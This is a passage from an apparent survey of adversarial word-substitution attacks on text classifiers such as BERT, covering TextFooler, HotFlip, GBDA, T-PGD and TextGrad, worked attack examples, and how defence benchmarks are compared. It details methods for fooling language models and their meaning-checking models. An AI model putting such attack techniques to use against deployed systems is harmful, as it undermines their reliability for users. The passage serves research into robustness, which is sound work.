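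Even if researchers agreed on constraints, they would still have to enforce them. Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that were supposed to satisfy all four constraints: TextFooler, and GeneticAttack, which repeatedly combines and alters its most successful attempts. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes had preserved the meaning, and set the pass mark at 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had turned a "riveting" and "romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer to negative, which was arguably correct for the altered review.

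A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Human judges could also tell altered film reviews from real ones with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ratings are rough, since Dyrmishi and colleagues report that ten people were surveyed.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between the original and altered texts to 0.98, and they rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The table gives the attack success rate against BERT before and after this tightening, in percent.

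| Dataset | Task | Original constraints | Tighter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of single sentences | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | The same, from more varied sources | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the drop came from the rule about individual words. Removing only that rule brought the attack's success rate on Yelp back up from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to just 5.8%. A single threshold, which each researcher is free to set, can therefore determine whether a model looks robust.

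Despite the low figures, BERT may have been vulnerable to other rewordings that keep the meaning. A threshold strict enough to exclude "motorbike" probably excludes many acceptable replacements too, and the attack could only swap single words. Morris and colleagues limited their conclusion to the synonym attacks of the time and left open how BERT would perform on good paraphrases.

The larger survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues reports results for each of the nine attacks. Readers gave 71.86% of the altered texts their original label, compared with 88.78% of unaltered texts. For two attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing between positive and negative. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from unaltered texts, but the same readers rated how well it preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. Most of TextFooler's examples are therefore valid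 if the rule is "keep the sentiment" but doubtful if the rule is "keep the meaning". Readers also thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. No attack did best on every criterion, so researchers would have to decide which criterion mattered most before choosing one of the nine as a standard.

### How many examples did annotators reject?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to build a human-checked set of adversarial texts. They ran a range of attacks on five language tasks and hired annotators to filter the results. They write in the abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled annotators, but according to their detailed figures, annotators never saw most of the examples.

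For the task of labelling sentences from film reviews, Wang and colleagues automatically discarded 62 of every 100 examples produced by the five attacks that change individual words, because those examples failed to fool two other models. They discarded another 16 because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Annotators rejected 12 of the remaining 22, which left ten. An example passed this last check only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and the label matched the original.

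Across the five tasks, the automatic filters removed 77–85% of the examples, and annotators rejected 53–71% of those they saw. That rejection rate is high, but it doesn't apply directly to unfiltered attacks. An example may fool three models because its correct label has changed, so the first filter may have raised the share of invalid examples. Some tasks are also hard without any attack. On MNLI, annotators who had passed the training agreed with the reference answer on only 80.4% of unaltered examples, so an unaltered example could also fail the four-out-of-five test.

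Rejection rates varied by type of attack. On the film-review sentences, annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples that reached them but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which misspells words. Readers can apparently work out the intended meaning more easily from a misspelling than from a bad synonym. The 63% is very different from TextFooler's result in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which counted individual answers and didn't select examples that fooled several models. Until researchers agree on how to measure validity, there is no single figure for how often TextFooler produces valid examples.

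### Fooling the model that checks the meaning

An attack may try thousands of candidate texts, too many for people to check whether each one still means the same as the original. Attacks therefore use a second model to estimate this, and that model can also make mistakes.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second is "Two men are sitting down". The model correctly answers that the second follows from the first. The attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly answers that the sentences now contradict each other. The change still counts as a successful attack, because the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that many attacks use to measure similarity, rates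 the old and new sentences as close enough. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, because it fools the similarity model instead of the model under test.

To measure the risk, he attacked the similarity models themselves. His program replaced at least three words with their opposites and checked whether the similarity score stayed above a threshold. An ordinary synonym attack using the same similarity model and threshold succeeded more than twice as often. The Universal Sentence Encoder separated the antonym examples from the ordinary adversarial ones better than a rival measure, BERTScore, in all nine comparisons, although in one the difference was almost zero.

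These results suggest that most reported successes are probably real errors by the tested model. They don't show how many are not, because an attack that deliberately inserts opposites behaves differently from one that looks for synonyms. An ordinary attack still tends somewhat to exploit the checker, because changing a text's meaning is an easy way to change a classifier's answer, and a search that keeps whatever works will favour meaning changes that the checker misses. Measures of fluency have similar problems. Xu and colleagues found that a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable English rated word salad as very acceptable.

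The standard test in vision doesn't have this problem, because a program can check whether a picture is inside the permitted set by subtracting one list of numbers from another.

### Better search or looser rules?

A published text attack usually comes with its own candidate set, constraints and search method. If it succeeds more often than an older attack, any of the three may be the reason.

The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than the GeneticAttack paper had. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, the order reversed. With TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With tighter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's advantage had come from its looser constraints. Its search was faster, though, because GeneticAttack's used more than 40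 times as many queries.

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made the comparison systematic by running the same search methods in three search spaces, each with a fixed source of replacement words and fixed constraints. One space took its replacements from neighbours in an embedding space, one from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and one from HowNet, a database that breaks words down into units of meaning. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, against BERT on Yelp reviews. The last column gives the average number of queries per successful attack in the embedding-based search space.

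| Search method | Embedding space | WordNet | HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change words in random order | 29.9 | 53.9 | 72.3 | 61 |
| Rank words first, as TextFooler does | 33.7 | 54.3 | 91.9 | 189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6 | 62.1 | 89.3 | 5,098 |
| Greedy: make the best single swap, repeat | 39.5 | 63.2 | 93.2 | 810 |
| Beam search: keep the eight best texts at each step | 42.7 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 5,546 |
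| Particle swarm: many texts improve in parallel | 47.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 20,279 |

Within the embedding space, the best search beats the worst by about 17 percentage points. Moving the greedy search from the embedding space to HowNet adds about 54 points. Even the worst search in HowNet does much better than the best in the embedding space. A paper could therefore introduce a poor search method, pair it with HowNet, and report a large improvement over a particle swarm limited to embedding neighbours.

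On shorter texts, how much the choice of search matters depends on the search space. On SNLI's sentence pairs, all ten search settings scored between 18.3% and 20.1% in the embedding space, but between 68.4% and 89.4% in HowNet. The greedy search scored 19.8% in the embedding space, 49.6% in WordNet and 87.3% in HowNet.

HowNet's high success rates don't mean that it reveals more genuine weaknesses, because its substitutions can change a sentence's meaning. One example in *Adversarial GLUE*, from an attack that uses HowNet, replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have influenced your life the most. Yoo and colleagues write that a larger search space corresponds to a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. They also note that papers often ignored the number of queries, so a method allowed 20,000 queries could appear beside one that used 200.

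### Which obstacle matters more?

In these experiments, the constraints on permitted texts generally affected the results more than the search method did. When Morris and colleagues attacked Rotten Tomatoes reviews, changing the search method moved the success rate by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while tightening the constraints lowered it by 76 points. Computer vision's history also suggests that a field can standardise without a perfect gradient method, since AutoAttack includes a random search that uses no gradients.

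The search problem should not be dismissed, because it matters a great deal to anyone who tests a single defence. Yoo and colleagues attacked ordinary models with no defence, and all but one of their ten search settings work without full access to the model. Against a defended model, a poor search can be badly misleading. Raina and colleagues' overconfident film-review classifier looked robust only until the attack could follow its confidence properly, even though the permitted words stayed the same. But researchers can measure progress on search, because if two attacks search the same set, the one that finds more errors is better.

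No such test can settle which texts to permit. Better models of meaning would help, but researchers would still have to decide whether an attacker may introduce a typing error or use an odd word. Human judgement doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words by hand fooled the classifier about half the time. In most comparisons, their texts were not significantly more or less natural than the machine's. Swapping single words until a model fails may tend to produce awkward sentences, whether a person or a machine does it.

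Text researchers could still agree on a convention, as vision researchers did with the limit of 8/255. They could publish a list of permitted replacements for every word in a test set, like the neighbour lists that provable defences already use. Every attack would then search the same set of texts, and success rates would be comparable. The drawback is greater than in vision, because a list short enough to exclude every bad synonym would also exclude many good ones, while a longer list would let in some bad synonyms and so count some correct answers as errors.

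## Which attacks have been proposed as a PGD for text?

PGD's small steps rarely lead from one word to another, so a gradient attack on text needs another way to change words. Four attacks from 2017 to 2022 tried three ways. HotFlip estimates the effect of a whole swap at once. GBDA and TextGrad give each possible word a probability, which can change gradually. T-PGD changes the word vectors and uses a language model to turn them back into words.

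### Estimating one swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wrote each character of a text as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Replacing the character $a$ with $b$ turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is therefore the difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

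One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every character at every position. Trying each replacement directly would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. Later gradient attacks on large language models rank replacements in much the same way.

HotFlip changes several characters by keeping the ten most promising partly altered texts and computing fresh gradients for each before choosing the next change. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a character-based classifier for AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on the original articles to 85.71% on the altered ones.

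HotFlip did much worse with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. The strict constraints probably explain much of the low success rate, but HotFlip's straight-line estimate is also less reliable when two words' vectors are far apart.

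### A probability for every token

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) proposed GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which chooses words only at the end. Until then, it gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary a probability at every position, and the model receives an average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by those probabilities.

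In the invented example from the previous section, "good" had the vector (0.5, 0.5) and a loss of 0.55, while "decent" had the vector (0.4, 1.3) and a loss of 1.34. If each has a probability of one half, the model receives their average, (0.45, 0.9), and the loss is 0.945. Raising the probability of "decent" raises the loss, and at a probability of 1 the model receives the vector of a real word, "decent", rather than a point between words like the one PGD on the vectors reached.

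The optimisation could still settle on a blend of several words. GBDA discourages this with a method called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $g_{ij}$ to the score $\Theta_{ij}$ of each token $j$ at position $i$ before converting the scores to probabilities:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is low, nearly all the probability goes to one token, so each noisy draw is close to a real text but still has a usable gradient. GBDA adjusts the scores for 100 steps, then draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that fools the model. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB.

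GBDA produced these low figures under loose limits on how it could change the texts. PGD returns to a permitted region after every step, whereas GBDA only adds penalties to the loss for unlikely wording and for drifting from the original meaning. Any token may therefore replace any other if the gain outweighs the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to compare two sentences. The first says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second is "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model changed its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

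GBDA is also wasteful because it uses a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the text. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so a 40-token text needs 1.2 million scores, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is wasteful in this way and that it can't insert or delete tokens.

### Moving the vectors and decoding them

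Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, stayed closer to the original PGD. Their attack, T-PGD, which they first posted in 2021, adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the word vectors and updates it using the gradient $g$:

$$\delta_i = \text{Proj}_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_{i-1} + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

After each step, T-PGD passes the altered vectors through the first several layers of a BERT model. The model's masked-language-model head, the component trained to fill in missing words, then converts the result into a sentence.

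In the previous section, an attack that rounded to the nearest word after every step always returned to the word "good". T-PGD also produces a sentence after every step, but it continues from the altered vectors rather than from the vectors of the new sentence. Small steps can therefore add up until the decoder outputs a different word.

The preprint *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2021) tests T-PGD in a harder setting than usual, where the attacker computes gradients on a separate BERT model and sees only the target's predicted labels. On SST-2, the version of SST with positive and negative labels, 97.00% of attacks on BERT succeeded. Replacing the perturbations with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the success rate to 47.48%. Using the gradient therefore roughly doubled the success rate, but decoding randomly altered vectors was already fairly effective.

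T-PGD's loss includes a term that rewards the decoder for reproducing the original sentence. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the attack's success rate rose to 100%, but the average similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Even with this term, human judges gave the original label to only 68% of the altered sentences, compared with 92% of unaltered ones. They gave the original label to 48% of the sentences altered by BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from a BERT model.

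T-PGD's limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the vectors rather than the text. The decoder determines which texts the attack can reach, so a researcher can't write down the set of permitted texts in advance.

### How TextGrad works

Hou and colleagues combined gradual probabilities with a fixed list of candidates in an attack called TextGrad. They explicitly aimed to give NLP a framework like PGD in vision.

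TextGrad first runs the original sentence through a masked language model once and takes the most likely tokens at each position as candidate replacements. It then removes word fragments and any opposites listed in WordNet. It replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

It then has to decide where to edit and what to insert. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack edits position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The variable $u_{ij}$ is 1 if candidate $s_{ij}$ is the chosen replacement at that position. The altered text has

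$$(1 - z_i)\,x_i + z_i \sum_j u_{ij} s_{ij}$$

at position $i$, where $x_i$ is the original token. At most $k$ of the $z_i$ may be 1, and each edited position gets exactly one replacement.

A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can't change in small gradient steps, so TextGrad lets both kinds of variable take any value between 0 and 1 and treats these values as probabilities. At each iteration, it uses them to draw 20 random versions of the text, in which every variable is 0 or 1 again. It then computes a gradient on each version and averages the gradients.

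For the word vectors, the gradient for $z_i$ is the model's gradient at position $i$ multiplied by the difference between the replacement's vector and the original's. This is HotFlip's estimate averaged over 20 differently altered texts. A swap that helps only in combination with another can therefore score well in the altered texts that contain both.

TextGrad tries to minimise the sum of a margin loss and a fluency penalty. The margin loss is

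$$\max\Big(Z_{t_0} - \max_{i \ne t_0} Z_i,\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_{t_0}$ is the model's score for the class it originally predicted and the other $Z_i$ are its scores for the remaining classes. It is zero once another class overtakes the original one, so from then on only fluency matters. The fluency penalty is the amount by which the edits make the text less likely according to the masked language model.

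### One iteration on a four-word review

For example, a classifier might correctly label the review "Clever film, superb cast" as positive. The numbers here are invented. The attack may edit one of the four words, a budget of 25%, and can replace "superb" with "fine" or "solid". At the start, each word has a 0.25 probability of being edited, and "fine" and "solid" each have a probability of 0.5.

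Suppose one random draw replaces only the third word, "superb", with "fine". The classifier gives "Clever film, fine cast" a positive score of 2.0 and a negative score of 1.1, so the margin loss is 0.9, down from 2.7 for the original review, which scored 3.1 and 0.4. The masked language model assigns a loss of 2.4 to "fine" and 2.1 to "superb", which adds a fluency penalty of 0.3. With equal weights, the total for this draw is 1.2.

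Suppose that after 20 such draws the average gradient for the four positions, scaled to length 1, is (−0.2, 0.4, −0.8, 0.4). The large negative third value means that editing "superb" lowers the total. TextGrad uses a step size of 0.8 and moves against the gradient:

$$(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25) - 0.8 \times (-0.2,\ 0.4,\ -0.8,\ 0.4) = (0.41,\ -0.07,\ 0.89,\ -0.07).$$

Probabilities can't be negative, and these four can't add up to more than 1, the number of permitted edits. The projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets any negative result to zero, which gives (0.26, 0, 0.74, 0).

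The candidates' probabilities are updated in the same way. If the gradient is 0.1 for "fine" and −0.3 for "solid", the step changes their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.42 and 0.74. Subtracting 0.08 from each brings the sum back to 1, leaving 0.34 and 0.66. The chance that a single draw produces "Clever film, solid cast" has risen from about 5% to 36%.

If the classifier labels that sentence negative, the attack has found an adversarial example, because the review is still favourable. TextGrad runs 20 iterations, draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent of those that fool the model. If none do, it restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times.

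### Results on undefended models

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with seven other attacks, and the table gives their results against BERT. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns a text higher probability, so lower values suggest more fluent text. BAE and BERT-Attack take candidates from a masked language model. BBA chooses its queries using a statistical model that predicts which swaps are likely to work. "Greedy" combines TextGrad's candidates with a search that ranks the words first, as TextFooler does.

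| Attack | Success on SST-2 (%) | Perplexity on SST-2 | Seconds per text on SST-2 | Success on AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.07 | 277.8 | not given | 49.27 |
| TextFooler | 82.84 | 431.4 | 1.03 | 59.43 |
| GBDA | 85.70 | 314.0 | 11.44 | 70.28 |
| BBA | 85.96 | 421.0 | 9.41 | 74.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.44 | 410.7 | 1.69 | 62.41 |
| BAE | 86.62 | 286.6 | 1.15 | 67.97 |
| Greedy | 87.79 | 427.7 | not given | 60.35 |
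| TextGrad | 93.51 | 266.4 | 3.65 | 74.51 |

Every attack except GBDA, which has no fixed budget, could change up to 25% of each text. TextGrad had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of five datasets and three models. The exception was BERT on AG News, where BBA succeeded slightly more often and produced much more fluent text (a perplexity of 147, against 303 for TextGrad).

The greedy attack helps separate the effect of better search from that of looser rules. On SST-2, switching from TextFooler to the greedy attack, which mainly changes the candidates, raises the success rate by about five percentage points. Switching from the greedy attack to TextGrad, with the same candidates, adds almost six more. On AG News, nearly all of TextGrad's advantage over TextFooler comes from the second switch. HotFlip also used TextGrad's candidates here, so its low scores reflect a weaker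 search. These comparisons favour TextGrad somewhat, because it computes 400 gradients per attempt and may restart. Without restarts, its success rate on SST-2 was 90.27%, and without restarts or random sampling it was 78.30%.

The edit budget affected success rates more than the choice of attack did. When attacks could change up to 5% of each sentence, TextGrad succeeded on 31.56% of SST-2 sentences and TextFooler on 14.56%. TextGrad led at every budget tested, but its success rate varied by more than 60 percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets.

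The perplexity figures don't measure whether the texts kept their labels. Hou and colleagues asked four people to label 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had attacked successfully. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE's. They had only two labels to choose from, so they agreed with the fooled classifier more often than with the original label. If the same rate held for all of TextGrad's successes on SST-2, only about 41% of its attacks would have produced a valid adversarial example, rather than 93.5%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that TextGrad is much better at finding changes that fool the classifier than at preserving a text's meaning.

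### Why not run PGD on the vectors alone?

An attack could add a small perturbation to the word vectors, as PGD does to pixels, without converting the result back to text. It would succeed if the model's answer changed. This is useful in adversarial training. *TAVAT* (2020), which proposes one such training method, notes that methods that build real altered texts are less efficient.

As a test, however, it can wrongly pass or fail a classifier. In the invented example, suppose the classifier makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 1. If the vector for "good" may move by at most 0.2, the loss can't rise above about 0.75, so the classifier passes. Yet it makes an error on "decent", which is 0.81 away and has a loss of 1.34. If the limit is 0.6, the classifier fails because PGD, which can choose vectors that don't correspond to any text, finds a point with a loss of 1.15. But the only replacement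 within that distance is "solid", which the classifier handles correctly.

In experiments, training on perturbed vectors protects only partly against real text attacks. HotFlip fooled Ebrahimi and colleagues' undefended news classifier on 98.16% of articles. Training with noise on the character vectors lowered this to 87.43%, and training on actual character swaps lowered it to 69.32%. Against word substitutions, the benefit can disappear. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, a model trained with PGD on its vectors had 8.73% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, compared with 8.57% for the undefended model. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, PGD training lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 9.94% to 5.35%.

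### Why none of them became the standard

All these attacks use gradients, which normally require full access to the model, but that only partly explains why none has become standard. PGD has the same requirement, and researchers who test a published defence can often get its weights. Gradients are harder to get for commercial systems that return only an answer, and for defences that rewrite the text before classifying it, because the rewriting may have no usable gradient. T-PGD and GBDA can also attack through a substitute model.

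Running time doesn't explain much for small classifiers either. At the speeds Hou and colleagues measured, attacking 1,800 short reviews would take TextGrad a little under two hours and TextFooler about half an hour. Longer texts and larger models would increase the difference in hours.

The candidate generator is a more serious problem. Hou and colleagues used BERT's masked language model to attack BERT and RoBERTa's to attack RoBERTa. So the permitted texts differed between the two models, and a lower success rate on one might only mean its candidates were worse. In vision, every model is attacked within the same box around the same picture. TextGrad can use candidates from any source, including a shared list of the kind described in the previous section, but researchers would first have to agree on one. GBDA has a related problem because it needs a language model with the same vocabulary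 as its target. The official code supplied one only for BERT, so Hou and colleagues couldn't run GBDA on their other two models.

Settings also vary between papers. GBDA succeeded on 85.70% of SST-2 texts against BERT in the TextGrad paper, but on 57.19% in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, most likely because the second paper gave GBDA access only to the target's labels. A standard attack would need to specify such settings in advance, as AutoAttack does. The TextGrad paper suggests building a similar ensemble for text because AutoAttack has succeeded in vision. It also acknowledges that TextGrad only substitutes words and can't insert, delete or rephrase.

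Hou and colleagues presented TextGrad at ICLR in 2023, but recent papers on defences tend to use older attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, a word-substitution attack based on WordNet, and cites 13 earlier papers to support that choice. Wang and Lin use TextFooler and TextBugger in their main comparison. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which defends detectors of machine-written text, varies the strength of PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and A2T. A2T uses gradients, but according to *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), it uses them to rank words by importance. *destroR* (2025), which studies attacks on Bengali classifiers, describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines.

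TextGrad does not seem to have become a routine test, though these few papers can't establish how often researchers use it. Convenience may be part of the reason. Morris and colleagues' TextAttack library offered 16 ready-made attacks in 2020, two years before TextGrad appeared, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* runs all three of its attacks through that library. Researchers also have a reason to keep using the same attacks as earlier papers, because they can then compare their results with those papers' results.

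## How are text defences compared now?

Most papers on text defences report a similar experiment. The researchers take a model already trained on large amounts of text, such as BERT, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of one task. They do this once with their defence and once without. They then run a few ready-made attacks on both versions, often from Morris and colleagues' TextAttack library, and report the accuracy under each attack in a separate column. Many papers also report the average across attacks.

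A typical recent example is *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, which proposes a defence called PURE. BERT turns a text into a list of vectors, one per token, which we can stack into a table $X$. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the largest share of the variation in these vectors and removes it from all of them:

$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}.$$

The hypothesis is that a few dominant directions make it easy for attackers to push a text across the boundary between two classes. The table shows part of the results for BERT on SST-2, in percent. The last column is the share of clean accuracy that the model loses, averaged over the three attacks. If the attacks skip texts that the model already gets wrong, this share equals the average attack success rate.

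| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.09 | 6.32 | 30.37 | 13.78 | 81.73 |
| PGD on word vectors | 91.21 | 12.63 | 36.57 | 22.30 | 73.87 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.32 | 18.07 | 42.39 | 22.19 | 69.83 |
| PURE | 90.88 | 30.37 | 47.17 | 36.02 | 58.35 |

PURE did better under all three attacks than any of the nine other defences in the comparison, but it lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model. Removing one direction from that model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% but didn't help against the other two attacks.

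All three attacks ran at TextAttack's default settings, and none was adapted to PURE. This matters because PURE uses a randomised algorithm to find $v_1$. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, PURE had 17.22% accuracy under TextFooler. A version without the randomness had 3.86%, close to the undefended model's 2.32%. On SST-2 the randomness mattered less (30.37% with it, 24.49% without). The paper speculates that unpredictability makes effective attacks harder to build, and counts this as an advantage. But Athalye and colleagues got past randomised image defences by averaging over many runs, and the paper didn't test an equivalent attack on PURE. Some of the MRPC gain may therefore come from the randomness interfering with TextFooler's search. Some may also be real, since removing the randomness lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs too, from 82.20% to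 75.77%.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler appears in almost every such comparison. Suppose a classifier is 96% confident that the review "A charming and clever film" is positive (the review and numbers are invented).

First, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures the model's confidence. Confidence falls to 71% without "charming", 80% without "clever" and 94% without "film". Deleting "A" or "and" doesn't change it. So TextFooler will try replacing "charming" first, then "clever".

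Next, it looks up the neighbours of "charming" in a counter-fitted embedding space, which researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move opposites further apart. Suppose it finds "delightful", "cute", "charms" and "bewitching". It discards "charms" because it is not an adjective, and "bewitching" because the Universal Sentence Encoder rates the resulting sentence as too different from the original.

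TextFooler then submits the two remaining versions to the classifier. The version with "delightful" scores 97% positive and the one with "cute" scores 78%, so TextFooler keeps "cute" and moves on to "clever". Replacing "clever" with "smart" lowers the score to 70%, but "crafty" lowers it to 38%. The label is now negative, so the attack stops with "A cute and crafty film".

This took ten queries: one for the original review, five for the deletions and four for the replacements. On a review of 200 words, the deletions alone would take 200 queries. TextFooler also ranks the words only once, on the original text, so the ranking stays the same even if replacing "charming" makes "film" more important than "clever".

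### Six ready-made attacks

TextAttack builds each published attack from interchangeable parts, and many of these attacks differ from TextFooler in only one or two parts. The table describes TextAttack's versions of six of the most common attacks.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Main constraints | How it ranks the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Deletes each word |
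| BAE | Predictions of a BERT masked language model | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Deletes each word |
| BERT-Attack | Predictions of a BERT masked language model | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Masks each word |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet | No similarity check | Masks each word, and also considers how much its best synonym would help |
| TextBugger | Misspellings, lookalike characters and embedding neighbours | Sentence similarity | Deletes each word |
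| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | Number of characters changed | Masks each word |

The six differ mainly in which texts they can produce. They search in nearly the same way: each ranks the words, works down the ranking and keeps the most damaging candidate at each position. They also need the same access, namely the model's confidence scores. (TextBugger also has a version that uses gradients.)

The list of attacks has hardly changed for years. Wang and Lin explain that TextAttack and OpenAttack, two popular libraries, include no attacks from after 2020. A researcher who wants to use a newer attack has to get its original code working on every defence in the comparison.

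### A first common protocol

Even when two early papers used the same attack, they often ran it differently. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, complained that papers varied the source of synonyms, the number of queries and the share of words an attack could change. As far as they knew, nobody had yet compared text defences under controlled conditions. They set four limits for every attack:

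- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 candidates. More candidates make an attack more successful, but they are less likely to be real synonyms.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in AG News articles, which average 44 words, and 10% in IMDB reviews, which average 208. Many attacks had no such limit, and some changed every word if necessary.
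- The number of queries is at most 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 for an average news article. That is enough for a greedy search to try every candidate at every position once.

Li and colleagues chose the second and third limits by loosening them step by step and measuring the accuracy of an undefended BERT under five attacks. Accuracy barely fell any further with more than 50 candidates per word, for example. This sensibly avoids wasted computation, but a limit that barely weakens an attack on an undefended model could weaken it more on a defended one. The query limit also put genetic algorithms and particle swarms at a disadvantage, since they were slow and did badly under it in preliminary tests. For the final comparison, Li and colleagues chose TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack because they had performed best of the five attacks.

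Li and colleagues also restricted which synonyms the defences could use. Some defences train a model on a word's synonyms as well as the word itself, and earlier papers had often given the defender the same synonym list as the attacker. Li and colleagues gave them different lists, since a real defender can't choose the attacker's vocabulary. On AG News, the accuracy of a defence called DNE under TextFooler was 44.9% with the attacker's list and 28.7% without it. The accuracy of SAFER, which combines the model's answers on many randomly altered copies of a text, fell from 46.6% to 31.8%. The rule is realistic, but it tests such defences on a broader claim than some of their designers made, because a certificate for one list of synonyms doesn't apply to another.

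They measured clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate and the average number of queries per attack, which indicates how much work an attacker has to do. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT with some of the 11 defences. TF is TextFooler, TB is TextBugger and BA is BERT-Attack.

| Defence | AG News, TF | AG News, TB | AG News, BA | IMDB, TF | IMDB, TB | IMDB, BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
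| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

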